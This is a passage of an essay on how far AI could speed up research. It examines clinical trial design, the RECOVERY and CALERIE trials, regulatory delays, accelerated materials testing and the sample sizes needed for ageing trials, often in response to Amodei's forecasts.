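| Running Phases I, II and III one after another | Both | Overlapping phases, at greater risk |

The British RECOVERY trial shows how much institutions can affect the speed of research. It enrolled its first Covid-19 patient in March 2020, nine days after researchers drafted the plan. In June they announced that the cheap steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The hospitals belonged to one national health service, the paperwork was short, and doctors collected little extra data. The trial also had biological advantages, because patients were plentiful and the researchers only needed to know who was alive after 28 days.

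RECOVERY also compared several drugs with one group of patients who received ordinary care. Testing five drugs this way takes six groups of patients, instead of the ten needed for five separate trials.

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so it takes many patients to detect the benefit. More effective drugs do need fewer patients, according to the standard formula for sample size, and regulators would also find it easier to decide on a very effective drug. But greater effectiveness does not always shorten the wait for approval. Amodei thinks that Covid-19 vaccines, which took nine months to win approval, should have taken about two. Volunteers in Moderna's trial received two injections 28 days apart, and the main analysis counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second. A two-month trial would have left under three weeks for people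 to fall ill after that. To meet his target, regulators would have had to let researchers infect volunteers deliberately, or approve the vaccine before anyone knew how well it worked. Either might have saved many lives, but both mean accepting more risk.

Faster official reviews would speed up drug development only slightly. The US Food and Drug Administration normally takes about ten months to review a new drug, and in 2025 it announced a program to review some drugs in one or two months. Even removing all ten months from a ten-year project would make it 9% faster.

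If AI produces many more drugs, clinical trials may run short of volunteers. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, warn that drugs tailored to narrow groups of patients could worsen the shortage, because each trial would have fewer people to choose from. For common diseases, tailoring should help on balance. In the earlier example of a drug that helps only a quarter of patients, a trial limited to those patients needs about 260 people instead of 6,400, and researchers would have to screen only about 1,040 to find them. The warning applies more to rare diseases, where a whole country may not have 260 suitable patients.

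### Three cases

How far AI could speed up a project depends on how long nature takes to show the result.

| | New battery material | Short-acting drug | Treatment to slow ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to see one result | Hours to days | Days to weeks | Years to decades |
| Main delay | Showing that it lasts, and making it in bulk | Setting up trials and finding patients | Waiting for people to age |
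| Most useful change | Robots and accelerated tests | Permanent trial networks | A reliable early measurement |

Robots and AI could shorten most of the early work on a new material. The material also has to last for years in use, but engineers can often test this faster with heat. Chemical reactions go faster at higher temperatures, and for a reaction with an energy barrier of 12 kcal/mol, the rate at 85 °C is about 30 times the rate at 25 °C. Four months in an oven can then stand in for ten years of use. This works only if the same reaction causes the damage at both temperatures. Manufacturers still have to learn to make the material in bulk, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that some ingredients, such as rare earth metals, come from few places. A speedup of ten times or more seems plausible for finding a material, but less plausible for getting it into millions of cars.

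A new antibiotic or painkiller shows its effect in each patient within days or weeks, so institutional delays account for most of the years its trials now take. Amodei expects that a drug could eventually go through the whole process in about a year. That seems possible for a drug with a large effect on a common condition, if hospitals are ready to begin and each phase starts as soon as the last one ends. Detecting rare side effects would still require many patients. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, researchers must treat about 30,000 people. But they can treat all of these people at the same time, so the larger number raises the trial's cost more than it extends its length.

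Ageing is by far the slowest to study. In adults, the risk of dying doubles about every eight years. Suppose that 1.5% of 65-year-olds die in a year, and that a new treatment makes people age 20% more slowly from the day they start it. At first the treated people are no younger than the others, so hardly any difference in deaths appears. The standard formula for the size of a trial gives:

| Length of trial | Deaths without treatment | Deaths with treatment | People needed per group |
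|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.55% | 1.54% | 13 million |
| 5 years | 9.0% | 8.6% | 84,000 |
| 10 years | 21.2% | 19.5% | 8,100 |
| 20 years | 55% | 48% | 680 |

A treatment that reversed ageing would be much easier to test than one that slowed it. If it immediately gave 65-year-olds the death rate of people eight years younger, a one-year trial would need only about 3,100 people per group. If biology permits a large reversal, a superhuman AI designing treatments might do better to aim for that than for a modest slowing.

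Amodei thinks human lifespan could double to about 150 years. He cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, but rats live only two or three years, so researchers can observe the whole effect. He suggests that human research may most need a reliable biomarker of ageing, one that a drug cannot improve without slowing ageing.

Scientists already have several candidate measures of ageing based on chemical marks on DNA that change with age. They can use blood samples stored decades ago to check how well each one predicts death in untreated people, and AI could help find better ones in the same samples. But like the extra heartbeats in CAST, a measurement that predicts death in untreated people may no longer do so once a drug changes it. In a trial called CALERIE, about 200 healthy adults either cut their calories or ate as usual for two years. In 2023 researchers reported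 that cutting calories slowed ageing by 2 to 3% according to one DNA measure, while two others showed no significant change. To find out which was right, researchers would have to follow people like these until many had died.
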